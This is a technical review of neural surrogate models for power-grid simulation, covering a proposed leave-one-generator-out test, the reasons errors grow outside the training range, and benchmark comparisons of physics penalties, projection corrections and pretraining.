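A fairly small experiment could settle the question for one grid. The 39-bus grid that Zelaya-Arrazabal and colleagues used is a good candidate. For each of its ten generators, the experimenters would train a surrogate on trips of the other nine, along with load steps and short circuits, and then test it on trips of the held-out generator. The held-out generator has to be running at the start of each test case and disconnect partway through. The surrogate should receive a description of that generator, such as its inertia, rating, governor and place in the network, so that it has more than an identifying number for a generator it has not seen.

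The test needs a second surrogate as a control, trained on the same number of cases but with the tenth generator's trips included. The difference between the two surrogates' errors on the test measures the error added by not training on those trips. Without this control, a large error would look like a failure to generalise even if the loss of that generator is simply hard to predict.

A further variant would show whether a model fails because the grid without the generator is unfamiliar or because the disturbance is. A trip amounts to a load step on a grid without the generator. One model could therefore be trained on data that exclude trips of the tenth generator but include cases in which it is out from the start, and a second model on data that exclude both. If only the second model fails, the difficulty is the unfamiliar grid. If both fail, it is more likely the disturbance.

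The errors should be sorted by the amount of generation lost. In the five test dispatches published for this grid without inverters, generator 10 produces between 680 and 866 MW, and no other generator produces more than 687 MW. Leaving its trips out of training would therefore also remove nearly all the largest losses. Tripping it at 400 MW as well as at 866 MW would show whether the surrogate's errors come from which generator trips or from the amount of power lost. The simulations should include governor limits and load-shedding relays.

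Results tables should list stable and unstable outcomes in separate columns. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* does this for short circuits, and reports that errors on unstable cases grew by less than 0.01 when several faults occurred at once. For trips, the table should give the error in the nadir for stable cases, the largest errors in voltage and rotor angle, and the number of unstable trips that the surrogate predicted as stable, which experimenters can count only if they keep the unstable runs.

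Simulating the trips would require at most 20,150 solver runs (ten generators, 13 output levels and 155 commitments), which at 20 seconds each would take one machine less than five days. Zelaya-Arrazabal and colleagues have already simulated the stable cases, so they could try a first version for the nadir by splitting those cases by generator.

A smaller test could also use an existing dataset. *High-Fidelity Digital Twin Dataset Generation for Inverter-Based Microgrids Under Multi-Scenario Disturbances* (2026) includes trips of each of ten generators and of all 45 pairs on a simulated microgrid. Leaving out every trip that involves one generator would still leave nine single trips and 36 pairs for training. But these generators connect through inverters, so a good result would not carry over to a grid that relies on the inertia of large rotating machines.

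## Why do errors grow outside the training range?

A surrogate's errors grow outside its training range for at least five reasons, some much better supported than others. More training data would remove only some of these causes.

### What a network does far from its data

Training adjusts a network's weights until its output is close to the solver's on the training cases. It doesn't constrain the output anywhere else. A smooth network usually stays accurate close to the training data, but further away its output depends mainly on how the network is built.

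The best-known result of this kind concerns ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its response consists of two straight pieces joined at a kink. Along any straight path through the space of inputs, a finite network has a finite number of kinks, and beyond the last one its output follows a straight line. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, proved this for ReLU networks of any depth:

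f(z·u) − (z·W·u + b) → 0 as z → ∞

Here u is a direction in the space of inputs, z is the distance along it, and W and b depend only on the direction. Networks built from tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, approach a constant instead. Ziyin and colleagues trained ReLU and tanh networks on samples of a sine wave between −5 and 5. Outside that interval, the ReLU predictions continued as straight lines and the tanh predictions flattened out.

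Arowolo and colleagues cite linear extrapolation to explain why their DeepONet failed on unseen line outages. However, neither result applies to their network, because it used sine activations. A sine never straightens or levels off, and it stays between −1 and 1, so this DeepONet's predictions can't follow a straight line indefinitely.

It is unclear whether sine activations extrapolate better. *Hard-constrained neural networks for modelling nonlinear acoustics* (2023) reports that networks with sine units continued periodic signals beyond the training period, but ReLU and tanh networks did not. Ziyin and colleagues consider pure sine units hard to train, because shifting a unit's input by a full cycle leaves its output unchanged, which creates infinitely many local minima. They proposed the activation x + sin²(x) instead. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022)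 reports that, in a repeat of their set-up, training often pushed the frequency as high as it would go and missed the correct solution.

This disagreement has little bearing on outages, because these experiments test extrapolation in time. Arowolo's model always predicts the same two-second window but extrapolates across disturbances, and a grid's response does not repeat as the disturbance grows.

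Good evidence supports the general point that training does not determine a model's output far from the data, but the claim that this particular model failed because it extrapolated linearly is not well supported. Linear extrapolation might even have worked well for the larger power changes, since damping in that test grid rises in proportion to the fall in frequency.

Extending the training cases to larger load steps lets the model interpolate where it previously had to extrapolate. The same applies to any other quantity that varies by degree. The model still has no information about bends in the grid's response beyond the new limit, such as the one where governors run out of reserve.

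### Outages have nothing between them

A line is either in service or out, so a new outage is not a larger version of an old one. Jolotia and Pareek express this with the linear (DC) approximation of a grid, in which the voltage angles θ follow from the power p entering at each bus:

θ = B⁻¹·p

The matrix B is a sum with one term, b·aaᵀ, for each line. The number b measures how strongly the line couples its two ends, and the vector a marks which buses those are. Losing a line subtracts its term from the intact grid's matrix B₀, and building a new line adds one:

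B₊ = B₀ + b·aaᵀ

For any vector v, vᵀ(b·aaᵀ)v equals b(aᵀv)², which is never negative. An outage therefore never raises vᵀBv, and neither does any weighted average of outage matrices. A new line raises it for some v, so no such average can equal B₊. For example, if two lines with b = 1 join two buses, B is 2. Losing one line reduces B to 1, and every weighted average of these values lies between 1 and 2, but adding a third line raises B to 3.

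The same algebra applies to the loss of a line that never failed in training. Averaging the other outages gives B₀ minus a weighted average of those lines' terms. No choice of weights makes that average equal the lost line's term, unless one of the other lines connects the same two buses.

Jolotia and Pareek's tests on steady-state surrogates partly support the argument. On a 118-bus grid, removing lines multiplied the fine-tuned GENCO model's power imbalance by up to 5.5, and adding a line multiplied it by up to 20. Fine-tuning on more cases kept reducing the error on the original grid, but on grids with an added line the error stopped falling at 10,000 cases. Even with 250,000 cases, it was more than ten times the error on the original grid.

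This argument does not explain everything. LUMINA and GridSFM were trained only on intact grids, so their training data included neither removed nor added lines, yet adding a line also hurt their accuracy more than removing one. Jolotia and Pareek caution that an analysis of the linear approximation is only indicative of the full power flow. An input that no average of the training cases can match requires extrapolation, but the error need not be large, since a conventional solver handles a new line without difficulty.

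Simulations can partly disconnect a line, which doesn't happen on real grids, by making it longer. A line m times as long contributes 1/m as much to the matrix B, so lengthening it moves B smoothly towards the matrix for an outage. Jolotia and Pareek tested models this way by lengthening 12 lines on the 118-bus grid. At the original lengths, the fine-tuned GENCO model was 7.6 times more accurate than the linear method. The two were equally accurate at about five times the original length, and at ten times the length GENCO's error was more than twice the linear method's. Training on lengthened lines might make some outages an extreme case of a change the model has been trained on, but each line would need its own training cases.

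Adding data on an outage missing from the training set removes the cause of the larger errors, as Arowolo's fine-tuning on 100 new cases showed. Adding more cases of outages already in the training set is unlikely to help much.

### What a generator trip adds

A generator trip changes the size of the problem as well as its numbers. On Arowolo's test grid, Kron reduction leaves a matrix Y that couples each pair of generators directly. When generator k trips, it stops injecting current, and the entries for the remaining generators become

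Y′ᵢⱼ = Yᵢⱼ − Yᵢₖ·Yₖⱼ / Yₖₖ

Suppose three generators are coupled in pairs with strength 1 and have no other connections. If one trips, the coupling between the other two rises to 1.5, because the tripped generator no longer holds the voltage at its terminal and that point now only passes current between them. On a larger grid, one trip can change the coupling between every pair of remaining generators.

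A generator trip also shrinks the matrix from three rows to two and removes the tripped machine's rotor angle and speed from the equations. No average of three-generator matrices gives a two-generator matrix. Arowolo's DeepONet always returns six quantities for each of three generators, so after a trip six of its 18 outputs would describe a disconnected machine.

Zhao and colleagues handle the change of size with a flag for each component, set to one if it is in service and zero if it is out. The model can then run on a grid with a missing machine, but it still needs training examples to learn the effect of the flag. It also takes the flag as input only at the start of a run. A trip partway through would have to be represented in the description of the disturbance, and the training disturbances include only load changes and short circuits.

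The algebra is certain, but its effect on accuracy is unknown because no one has run the leave-one-generator-out test. Training on a generator's trips would remove this cause of error for that generator, at least on the networks in the training data.

Those networks change often. In *Power Grid Behavioral Patterns and Risks of Generalization in Applied Machine Learning*, Li, Drgona and colleagues (2023) examined one day of records from a large utility in the eastern United States. Generators switched on or off more than 300 times among about 2,000 generating buses, and lines changed status 137 times among about 17,000. The team also fitted several anomaly detectors to data from ten versions of a network, and the detectors performed poorly on three other versions. The detectors are much simpler than a dynamic surrogate, so this is weak evidence about surrogates. The switching counts are more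 useful because they suggest that an operator's grid will regularly be in a configuration that no training case matches exactly.

### Crossing a threshold

As the first section's single generator showed, a slightly larger disturbance can turn a bounded swing into a runaway. A simpler version, without damping and with a line that can carry at most 1 unit of power, shows why a model may get no warning of this:

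M·d²δ/dt² = Pₘ − sin δ

The constant M is proportional to the generator's inertia. The generator starts in balance at Pₘ = 0.3, which puts the rotor angle at 17 degrees. Turbine power then jumps to a higher value and stays there.

At first the turbine delivers more power than the line carries away, so the rotor speeds up. On a plot of power against angle, the area between Pₘ and the sine curve over this stretch is the accelerating area. *Generalized Equal Area Criterion for Stability Analysis of Nonlinear Oscillators* (2020) equates this area with the kinetic energy the rotor gains. Once the rotor passes the new balance angle, the line carries away more power than the turbine delivers, and the rotor slows down. It stops when the decelerating area equals the accelerating area.

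The rotor has only a limited distance in which to stop. If the new balance angle is δₛ, the sine curve falls back below Pₘ at π − δₛ, and *A Nonlinear Negative Imaginary Systems Framework with Actuator Saturation* (2023) gives this angle as the furthest the rotor can swing and still return. Beyond it, the turbine again delivers more than the line can carry, so the rotor accelerates and the generator loses synchronism. The two areas are

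accelerating = Pₘ·(δₛ − δ₀) + cos δₛ − cos δ₀

largest decelerating = 2·cos δₛ − Pₘ·(π − 2δₛ)

where δ₀ is the starting angle. The table gives the results for three steps from 0.3.

| Turbine power after the step | Accelerating area | Largest decelerating area | Peak angle | Furthest angle of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.315 | 77° | 136° |
| 0.81 | 0.150 | 0.158 | 117° | 126° |
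| 0.82 | 0.157 | 0.145 | None | 125° |

The threshold is about 0.814. Immediately after the step, the rotor accelerates only 2% faster at 0.82 than at 0.81, but it swings back at 0.81 and never does at 0.82.

Suppose a surrogate trains on steps up to 0.7. The rotor swings back in every training case, peaking at 58 degrees for a step to 0.6 and 77 degrees for a step to 0.7. A straight line through those two peaks predicts 97 degrees at 0.81 and 99 degrees at 0.82. The prediction at 0.81 is 20 degrees too low, and at 0.82 there is no peak because the rotor doesn't swing back.

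A model without built-in physics could not learn the threshold from ten thousand more cases below 0.7. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. If a system can settle into more than one long-term behaviour, infinitely many models can reproduce one behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about another by at least some fixed amount. The paper's examples include a damped, driven pendulum. The swing equation with damping is also a pendulum equation, for a pendulum under a constant twisting force.

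The proof shows only that bad models exist, but the experiments indicate that training tends to produce them. Göring and colleagues used an oscillator that can settle into either of two states and trained three standard types of model on trajectories leading to one of them. All three failed on the other state, no matter how many trajectories the researchers added from the first. Training on data from both states quickly solved the problem.

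In the same study, 20 networks that already reproduced both states were trained further on data from only one. Their error for the other state rose about 20-fold. Fine-tuning a surrogate on stable cases alone could similarly increase its error on unstable ones.

One notable counterexample involves reservoir computers, which are networks with random, fixed internal connections and trained output weights. In *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse*, Kong, Fan and colleagues (2020) trained such networks at three settings on the safe side of a threshold, then moved the setting past it, and the networks predicted the collapse. In a model of a food chain, the predicted threshold averaged 0.9997 over 500 networks, compared with a true value of 0.99976.

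In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) repeated this kind of test with transformers, including on a small model of voltage collapse. They trained the models at three loads between 2.98968 and 2.98978 and tested them at 2.98983, just past the threshold. The reservoir computers predicted the collapse, but the transformers never did, even with at least 100 times as much training data.

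A model can sometimes predict a collapse that its training data don't contain, but this probably depends on the system being chaotic. In the chaotic systems that Kong and colleagues studied, the path touches the boundary of the safe region when the system reaches the threshold. Just before that, the path already runs close to the boundary, so the training data contain information about it. Data from a rotor that never swings beyond 77 degrees contain no such information about what happens at 125 degrees. The training loads in the voltage example were also extremely close to the threshold, and Kong and colleagues expect the error to grow with distance from it.

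Adding training data from both sides of the threshold removes this cause of error, as Schlegel and colleagues' tests with unstable cases also showed. However, the model must also be able to represent the behavior in that data. Zhao and colleagues kept runs with loss of synchronism in their training data, but DynGridFM evolves an internal state whose size can only shrink, and its predictions are a fixed linear function of that state's movement. The predictions therefore cannot grow without limit. This is usually desirable, but it means the model can approximate a runaway rotor's growing angle for only a few seconds, using a large, slow swing.

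### Cases that never reach the training set

Solvers sometimes fail, and researchers usually discard the failed cases. Zhao and colleagues lost 26% of their attempts this way, mostly at high load.

The gap this leaves is smaller than it could have been. The team's range ran from 80% to 120% of normal load. If all the failures had come from the top of that range, no case above about 110% would have remained, but one of the published test cases has a load 13.2% above normal.

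Cases missing from the training data may not matter on an ordinary day. Total load at the utility Li and colleagues studied stayed within 8% of its daily average. The missing cases matter on the hottest and coldest days, when the grid is also least able to withstand a generator trip.

Drawing more cases by the same rule does not close the gap, because those where the solver fails are still discarded. Retrying the solver from a better starting point may recover some of them. If no balanced state exists, there is no trajectory to learn, but the failure is still useful, and researchers could keep it as a label.

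Some gaps in the training data are deliberate. For example, Arowolo's and Zelaya-Arrazabal's teams kept only stable cases. Measurements from real grids also include little data on collapse, because operators work hard to prevent it and recordings end soon after it begins.

The same filter can make test results look better than they should. When Jolotia and Pareek lengthened lines, they measured GENCO's error only on the 531 samples, apparently out of 1,000, that had a solution at every length. Error can't be measured without a correct solution to compare against, but the resulting score leaves out the samples in which the grid came closest to failing.

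Nobody appears to have measured how much discarding cases adds to a dynamic surrogate's error. Zhao and colleagues could estimate it by sorting their test errors by load. The best indirect evidence comes from Bhattacharva and Bagchi, who found that accuracy at heavy load improved once the training set contained some heavily loaded cases.

### Errors that become inputs

Some surrogates predict one short time step, use the result as the next input, and repeat, so errors can build up. An error can also push the predicted state outside the training range, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

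The step to 0.81 in the example above shows how this can change the outcome. The rotor should stop at 117 degrees, 9 degrees short of the furthest angle from which it can return. A model that predicts the whole trajectory at once can overshoot this peak by 10 degrees and still predict the return correctly. If a step-by-step model makes the same error, its next input is a state from which the rotor would run away even under the exact equations.

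Accuracy over a single step is therefore weak evidence that a model will be accurate outside its training range. Zhai and colleagues accepted a model as trained only after it stayed accurate for several oscillations while running on its own predictions. Their transformer models passed this test at the training loads but still missed every collapse.

Errors in component surrogates also feed back through the rest of the simulator, as Shen and colleagues found when their accurate network failed in the simulated New England grid. But feedback can't explain the largest errors in the earlier sections. Arowolo's DeepONet and Bhattacharva and Bagchi's Fourier operators failed on unseen outages and heavy load, even though they predict the whole trajectory at once and never reuse their own predictions.

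Feedback also has an advantage. Kong's reservoir computers could predict a collapse because feeding each output back as the next input made them dynamical systems that could collapse too.

More data reduces the error of each step, and it helps most if some training cases start slightly off the true path, so that the model learns to predict from states like those its own errors produce. More data can't entirely stop errors from growing, because near a threshold the grid's own equations drive neighbouring trajectories apart, so even a very small error grows.

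## Do physical equations or broader pretraining make a model robust?

New training cases reduce errors mainly near those cases, so developers have looked for information that applies more widely. Two sources are the grid's equations, which hold for both generator trips and small load changes, and data from other grids. So far, the equations have made surrogates most robust when a program enforces them during prediction. Pretraining on other grids has mostly reduced the number of simulations needed for a new grid, and hardly anyone has tested a pretrained dynamic surrogate outside its training range.

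### Penalty, structure and correction

The simplest way to use the equations is to add a penalty during training. The usual loss measures how far the surrogate's output is from the solver's, and the penalty measures how badly the output violates the equations:

loss = error against the solver + λ · average squared residual

The residual is the amount left when the model's output is substituted into a physical expression that should equal zero. In a power flow, it is the mismatch between the power entering and leaving a bus. The weight λ sets how heavily the training loss penalizes the residual. Models trained this way are usually called physics-informed neural networks. The penalty acts only during training, so the finished model is an ordinary network whose parameters differ from those it would have learned without it.

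A developer can instead build a property into the model's structure, so that it holds for any weights. Suppose a network N(t) helps to predict a rotor angle that starts at δ₀ and changes at the rate ω₀. If the prediction is

δ(t) = δ₀ + ω₀·t + t²·N(t)

then the starting angle and speed are exact whatever N returns, because t² and its slope are both zero at t = 0. Nothing guarantees the angle one second later.

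A solver can also correct the surrogate's answer at prediction time by adjusting it to satisfy the equations and limits. Loop-OPF, which consists almost entirely of solver steps, is an extreme example. The correction takes computing time for each new case, but it uses that case's equations rather than those of the training cases.

### A severe load shift

The best comparison of penalties and corrections comes from steady-state surrogates. In *ML-OPF-Bench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a range of methods for optimal power flow on the same 10,000 solved cases per grid. They then tested the trained models under two shifts on a 118-bus grid. The mild shift raised the standard deviation of the loads from 12% to 25%. The severe shift used a public library's heavily loaded version of the same grid, which has different operating limits as well as different loads.

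The table shows how far the answers exceeded the limits in the linear (DC) version of the problem. Each score is the sum of the largest excess at an ordinary generator, the excess at the generator that balances the grid, and the largest line overload, averaged over the cases. Generator excesses are in units of power, usually 100 MW each, and overloads are fractions of a line's rating.

| Method | Familiar loads | Mild shift | Severe shift |
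|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.030 | 0.099 | 27.6 |
| Penalty with fixed weight | 0.005 | 0.022 | 32.6 |
| Penalty with adaptive weights | 0.004 | 0.022 | 32.6 |
| Penalty on the conditions for an optimum | 0.048 | 0.191 | 28.5 |
| Penalties and cost, without solver answers | 0.000 | 0.007 | 32.0 |
| Fixed-weight penalty plus projection | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Three of the four penalties clearly helped on familiar loads and under the mild shift, but none helped under the severe one. The full AC equations gave a similar result, with scores between 21 and 42 for the penalty methods and 27 for the plain network. With these equations, the fixed-weight penalty did not help even on familiar loads, where it scored 0.078 against the plain network's 0.076. That model took 5.8 hours to train, compared with 35 seconds for the plain network.

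The severe shift changed generator limits as well as raising the load. The networks' inputs describe the loads but not the limits, so the models could not respond to a changed limit. Six of the DC models exceeded a generator's limit by almost exactly the same amount, 2.06 units, probably because each kept the generator at its old maximum. But most of the violation came from the balancing generator, which ended up 18 to 30 units outside its limits in the plain and penalty-trained models, presumably because the other generators supplied far too little for the higher load.

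The projection in the last row finds the permitted dispatch P closest to the surrogate's dispatch P̂:

minimise ½‖P − P̂‖², subject to power balance and all limits

It used the new limits, which the network never received. Under the severe shift it took 7.4 milliseconds per case, compared with 0.45 for the network alone and 420 for a conventional solver. The resulting dispatch broke no limits but cost 3.8% more than the cheapest one. On familiar loads, the extra cost was 0.09%.

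For the AC problem, Liu and colleagues tested a repair method that calls an optimal power flow solver whenever the surrogate's answer breaks a limit. It matched the reference solutions under the severe shift, but took 600 milliseconds per case, longer than the 433 milliseconds they report for a conventional solver. Even the familiar test cases all triggered the repair, so the surrogate saved no time on this grid. On a 300-bus grid, the repair method took 1.6 seconds instead of 14.1, but failed in 10.8% of cases. Liu and colleagues rightly caution that these results reflect both how well the network generalises and the optimiser's ability to use new constraints.

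A correction also enforces only the limits it includes. One method in the benchmark adjusts generators that exceed their reactive-power limits, but under the severe shift it left the balancing generator 27.6 units outside its active-power limits.

Corrections are harder to apply to a dynamic surrogate because it has to predict the whole trajectory correctly, not only the final balance. A solver can quickly recalculate the voltages for the predicted rotor angles, but to correct the angles it has to integrate the equations over time, which is the work the surrogate was supposed to replace.

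### Why a penalty need not hold elsewhere

Penalizing the residual of a physical equation during training makes that residual small at the points where the developer evaluates it. The equation may hold everywhere, but the penalty adjusts the network's weights using only those points.

The simple governor model from the second section shows what can go wrong. When a fraction s of the load is missing, frequency drops by a fraction x, where

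min(20x, 0.10) + x = s

Suppose a network learns x = s/21 from cases with s up to 0.10. The equation in the penalty includes the governors' limit, but no training case reaches it, so the network's residual is exactly zero in all of them. At s = 0.15 the network predicts a drop of 0.36 Hz instead of 2.5 Hz, and substituting its prediction into the equation leaves 4.3% of the load without supply.

A developer could evaluate the penalty at s = 0.15 without running a solver, since computing a residual takes only the equation and the network's output. The best argument for penalties is that they can extend training to cases nobody has simulated. *Modal–Augmented Chebyshev Physics–Informed Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Power Systems* (Nosrati, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties this way in a single-generator benchmark. The 40 points of solver data cover only the lowest and highest turbine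 power, plus some starting angles. Between those two powers, the networks learn the motion from penalties at 8,000 points. An ordinary physics-informed network predicted the rotor angle there with an average error of 1.59%.

The penalty points still have to include the cases the model is meant to handle. For a generator trip, the developer would need to write the equations of the grid without that generator and evaluate them during training. That might well work, but none of the dynamic studies discussed here tried it.

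A small residual does not guarantee a small error either, even at the penalty points. The swing equation has a different solution for each starting angle and speed, and every solution has a residual of zero. One network that Nosrati and colleagues tested had the lowest training loss but the largest error among the neural networks, 3.14% in angle and 13.6% in frequency. Its starting speed was wrong by up to 0.098 radians per second, when the correct speed was 0.1. Its trajectories obeyed the equation but started from the wrong state.

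The team fixed this by changing the structure. They calculated the small-swing approximation δ_lin, which starts from the correct angle and speed, and let the network add only a correction that vanishes at the start:

δ(t) = δ_lin(t) + (t/T)²·N(t)

where T is the length of the simulation. The angle error fell from 3.14% to 0.29%. The approximation alone had an error of 6.39%, so the network still did much of the work.

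This structure describes swings around the balanced angle arcsin(P/B), where P is the turbine power and B is the most power the line can carry, here 0.2. It cannot be used when P exceeds B, because the generator then has no balanced angle. The tests covered values of P from 0.08 to 0.18.

### A network for each phase of a fault

*Event-Structured Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Differentiable Critical Clearing Boundaries* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a network that combines a penalty with a more elaborate structure. The network predicts rotor movements and the critical clearing time, the longest a fault can last before generators lose synchronism.

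A fault changes the equations when it begins and again when protection clears it. Rotor angles and speeds can't jump at those moments, but the rates at which the speeds change can. A single smooth network tends to blur such a change. Hao and colleagues therefore treat the phases separately:

- Before the fault, the model returns the balanced state exactly.
- During the fault, one network predicts the movement from the time and the severity of the fault. It does not receive the clearing time, so a later event cannot affect an earlier prediction.
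- After clearing, another network starts from the state that the fault network predicts for that moment.

In each of the last two phases, the model blends a short-time formula derived from the swing equation with the network's output. The formula dominates just after the change, and the network's output dominates later. The state and its rate of change are therefore consistent with the equations at the start of each phase, whatever the network's weights are.

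The main test used a 30-bus grid with six generators and a fault halfway along one line, which returned to service afterwards. The team trained the model on 2,601 combinations of severity and clearing time. They tested it on 7,600 combinations between those used in training, and on faults up to 20% more severe than any in training. The table gives the typical angle error and the average error in critical clearing time.

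| Model | Angle, inside range | Angle, beyond | Clearing time, inside range | Clearing time, beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single physics-informed network | 5.5° | 21° | 6.7 ms | 14.6 ms |
| Physics-informed DeepONet | 15° | 49° | 1.9 ms | 12.0 ms |
| Separate phases, joined by a penalty | 0.9° | 14° | 1.5 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Event-structured network | 0.7° | 10° | 0.3 ms | 1.3 ms |

The event-structured network was the most accurate throughout, and an error of 1.3 milliseconds in a clearing time would be harmless. But its angle error grew about 14-fold, so the structure did not stop the predicted trajectories from becoming less accurate.

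Removing the penalty also raised the error in clearing time inside the training range from 0.3 to 4.1 milliseconds. Replacing the exact join between phases with a penalty raised the clearing-time error to 1.1 milliseconds and made the angle error seven times larger. This is consistent with Liu's results, where penalties also helped as long as the loads resembled those in the training data.

The hardest test fault was 20% more severe than the worst training fault, but it lowered the voltage only slightly further. The severity, α, sets the strength of a connection to ground at the middle of the line. From the paper's formulas, the voltage at that point is 4/(4 + α) of the average at the line's two ends. That is 80% for the most severe training fault (α = 1) and 77% for the hardest test (α = 1.2), compared with zero for a solid short circuit.

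Hao and colleagues also prove a bound on the error, which multiplies the residual in each phase by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the simulation. If neighbouring trajectories can separate at a rate of 3 per second, for example, the factor over 1.5 seconds is about 90. The proof concerns the residual at every instant and severity, and they note that a small average over a finite number of training points does not guarantee a small residual everywhere.

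No published result tests the network on a contingency missing from its training. The team trained a separate model for each contingency, or gave each one its own output network in a shared model, so a new fault location would have no network. In a test with two faults, sharing helped most when data were scarce. With 10% of the data, the shared model predicted trajectories better than separate models did with all of it. With half the data or more, the separate models predicted clearing times more accurately.

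None of the contingencies is a generator trip. The closest is a test on a nine-bus grid in which one generator's turbine power rises by up to 125% and then returns to normal. The design could probably handle a trip, because the remaining rotors keep their speeds and angles when a generator disconnects, but someone would have to train a phase for the grid without that generator. The model also needs to be given the sequence of events in advance. On 9 August 2019, Britain's relays acted in response to frequency changes, so nobody could have listed those events beforehand.

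A model that obeys the equations is also only as accurate as they are. Hao and colleagues used the swing equation with fixed generator voltages. On the nine-bus grid, clearing times from a solver for these simplified equations differed from those of a full network simulation by 12.1 milliseconds on average, and the surrogate's differed by 13.1, so nearly all the surrogate's error came from the simplification. The surrogate was also only 1.9 times as fast as that solver at finding clearing times for the 30-bus grid on one processor core, while other surrogates achieve speedups of several hundred times.

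### What pretraining has been tested on

Pretraining exposes a model to many systems before it is trained on the grid of interest. The aim is for it to learn general grid dynamics and so perform better in cases that the grid's own data do not cover. The three main dynamic studies hardly test this.

| Model | Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Test | Outside the training range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASS-ODE-Power | 40 GB of trajectories from many kinds of system | 1 GB of grid simulations | Small load steps on a 39-bus grid | New buses, but familiar disturbances |
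| Chronos-2 | General time series | 1,431 load events on a nine-bus grid | 178 events from the same set | No |
| DynGridFM | 18,000 runs on nine grids | Up to 400 runs on a tenth | 400 runs on the tenth, drawn by the same rule | Not after fine-tuning |

LASS-ODE-Power, from Li and colleagues, continues a trajectory from its measured opening. It divides the time span into segments and models an internal state z in each segment with a linear equation, dz/dt = A·z + b. For fine-tuning, the team sorted the grid data into clusters of similar trajectories and learned a small adjustment to the model's weights for each cluster. A new trajectory gets a blend of these adjustments, weighted by its similarity to each cluster. These similarity weights always add up to one, so even a trajectory unlike any of the clusters gets a blend of their adjustments.

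The frequency test used load changes of 0.1 units, the smallest of the four sizes the team simulated. If a unit is the usual 100 MW, each change was 10 MW, on a grid whose largest generator can produce more than 800 MW. The fine-tuning data included trajectories from bus 30 but none from buses 31 to 33. When load fell, the mean squared error was 0.0009 at bus 30 and between 0.0012 and 0.0037 at the new buses. When load rose, which is more dangerous, the error was 0.007 at bus 30 and between 0.026 and 0.035 at the new buses.

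The model's errors on load increases were about four to five times as large at the new buses as at bus 30. It still outperformed the other pretrained models in the comparison, but its lead over the next best shrank from a factor of five at bus 30 to less than two. The test is easier than the label "zero-shot" suggests, because all four buses belong to the same grid, where frequencies move almost together after a disturbance, and the model receives the first 20% or 40% of the trajectory it has to predict.

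Miguel and colleagues provide better evidence on what fine-tuning adds, though they tested only within the training range. They first gave Chronos-2 twelve example events as context, without changing its weights. Its average frequency error was 0.216 Hz with randomly chosen examples and 0.101 Hz with the examples most similar to the test event. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 reduced the error to 0.011 Hz, compared with 0.069 Hz for a graph network trained from scratch.

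Because similar examples help the model, it may do worse on generator trips when it has only load events to draw on and so nothing similar to retrieve. The team also tried to train the same architecture from random weights, and every run failed to converge, which they take as support for pretraining. However, their training method adjusts only a small set of added weights. If they used it unchanged, most of the network stayed random, and failure would be unsurprising.

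Adding a physics penalty to the fine-tuning made little difference. It reduced the frequency error by 7% and the voltage error by 8%, but slightly increased the angle error. The penalty checks the power balance at each instant, at load buses and at buses with neither load nor generation. It omits the swing equation, so it does not directly penalise a frequency that falls too slowly if the voltages are consistent with the loads.

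### DynGridFM on a tenth grid

DynGridFM, from Zhao and colleagues, comes closest to the idea of learning how grids work in general. It represents each bus, machine and controller as a list of 128 numbers, and uses the same small networks to produce these lists for every grid. The connections between components determine how the lists influence one another. The model can therefore run on grids of different sizes.

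As described in the first section, its training data covers loads from 80% to 120% of normal, sometimes with one machine out from the start, followed by a load change or a short circuit. On the nine pretraining grids, the median error on new cases was between 0.0007 and 0.010. On the tenth grid, which has 48 generators, it was 0.064 after fine-tuning on 400 runs. These are squared errors relative to the size of the movement, so 0.064 corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of the movement.

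Zhao and colleagues suggest that the error is higher because the tenth grid has nearly twice as many generators as any of the other nine, and some of its component parameters fall outside their ranges. It also had only a fifth as many training runs. Pretraining reduced the number of simulations needed, since fine-tuning on 256 runs worked better than training from scratch on 400. But the test cases had the same load range and kinds of disturbance as the fine-tuning cases, so the result shows how quickly the model adapts to a grid, not how well it predicts the effects of a new kind of event.

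The choice of grids limits what the model could have learned about generator trips. Only three of the ten grids have governors. The tenth has none, so fine-tuning on it gives the model no examples of governors slowing a fall in frequency or running out of reserve.

The model's internal equations raise a further doubt. As the previous section explained, DynGridFM's internal state can only shrink, so the model can follow a runaway rotor's angle for only a few seconds. The state z follows dz/dt = K·z, and Zhao and colleagues construct the matrix K so that

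d‖z‖²/dt = −2·(γ₁z₁² + γ₂z₂² + …)

where every γ is positive. As z approaches zero, every prediction settles at a constant value. In other words, the model eventually predicts that the grid comes to rest after any disturbance.

When a generator loses synchronism, the power on nearby lines keeps oscillating. It oscillates once each time the rotor gains a full turn on the rest of the grid, so the oscillations get faster as the rotor speeds up. The model would probably match this behavior poorly, because its oscillations fade and have fixed frequencies within each run.

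This is an inference from the published equations rather than a test result. Zhao and colleagues could check it by separately reporting the errors for runs that lose synchronism. The equations in LASS-ODE-Power don't have this restriction, because a linear equation with an unrestricted matrix A can describe growth as well as decay. A built-in structure helps only if the real grid has the property it enforces, and a grid does not always settle.

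### More grids and random outages

The steady-state models that Jolotia and Pareek tested at higher loads had been pretrained on many grids, but their errors still grew when load went outside the training range. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (November 2026), Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues examined more directly whether training on varied grids helps. They trained three graph neural networks on grids with 30, 57 and 118 buses and tested them, without fine-tuning, on a 500-bus grid.

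Models trained on all three small grids did about as well as models trained on the 118-bus grid alone, and still worse than models trained on the 500-bus grid. Three grids may have been too few, but the result gives little reason to expect that adding more small grids would be enough to match training on the 500-bus grid.

Replacing the usual loss with the power imbalance at each bus improved two of the three networks. The third did not improve, probably because its original loss already included a physics penalty. Including physics in training therefore helped on unfamiliar cases in this test, though it did not under the severe shift in Liu's benchmark. One difference is that these networks receive the new grid's line data, or at least its connections, as input, whereas most of the networks in Liu's benchmark received only the loads.

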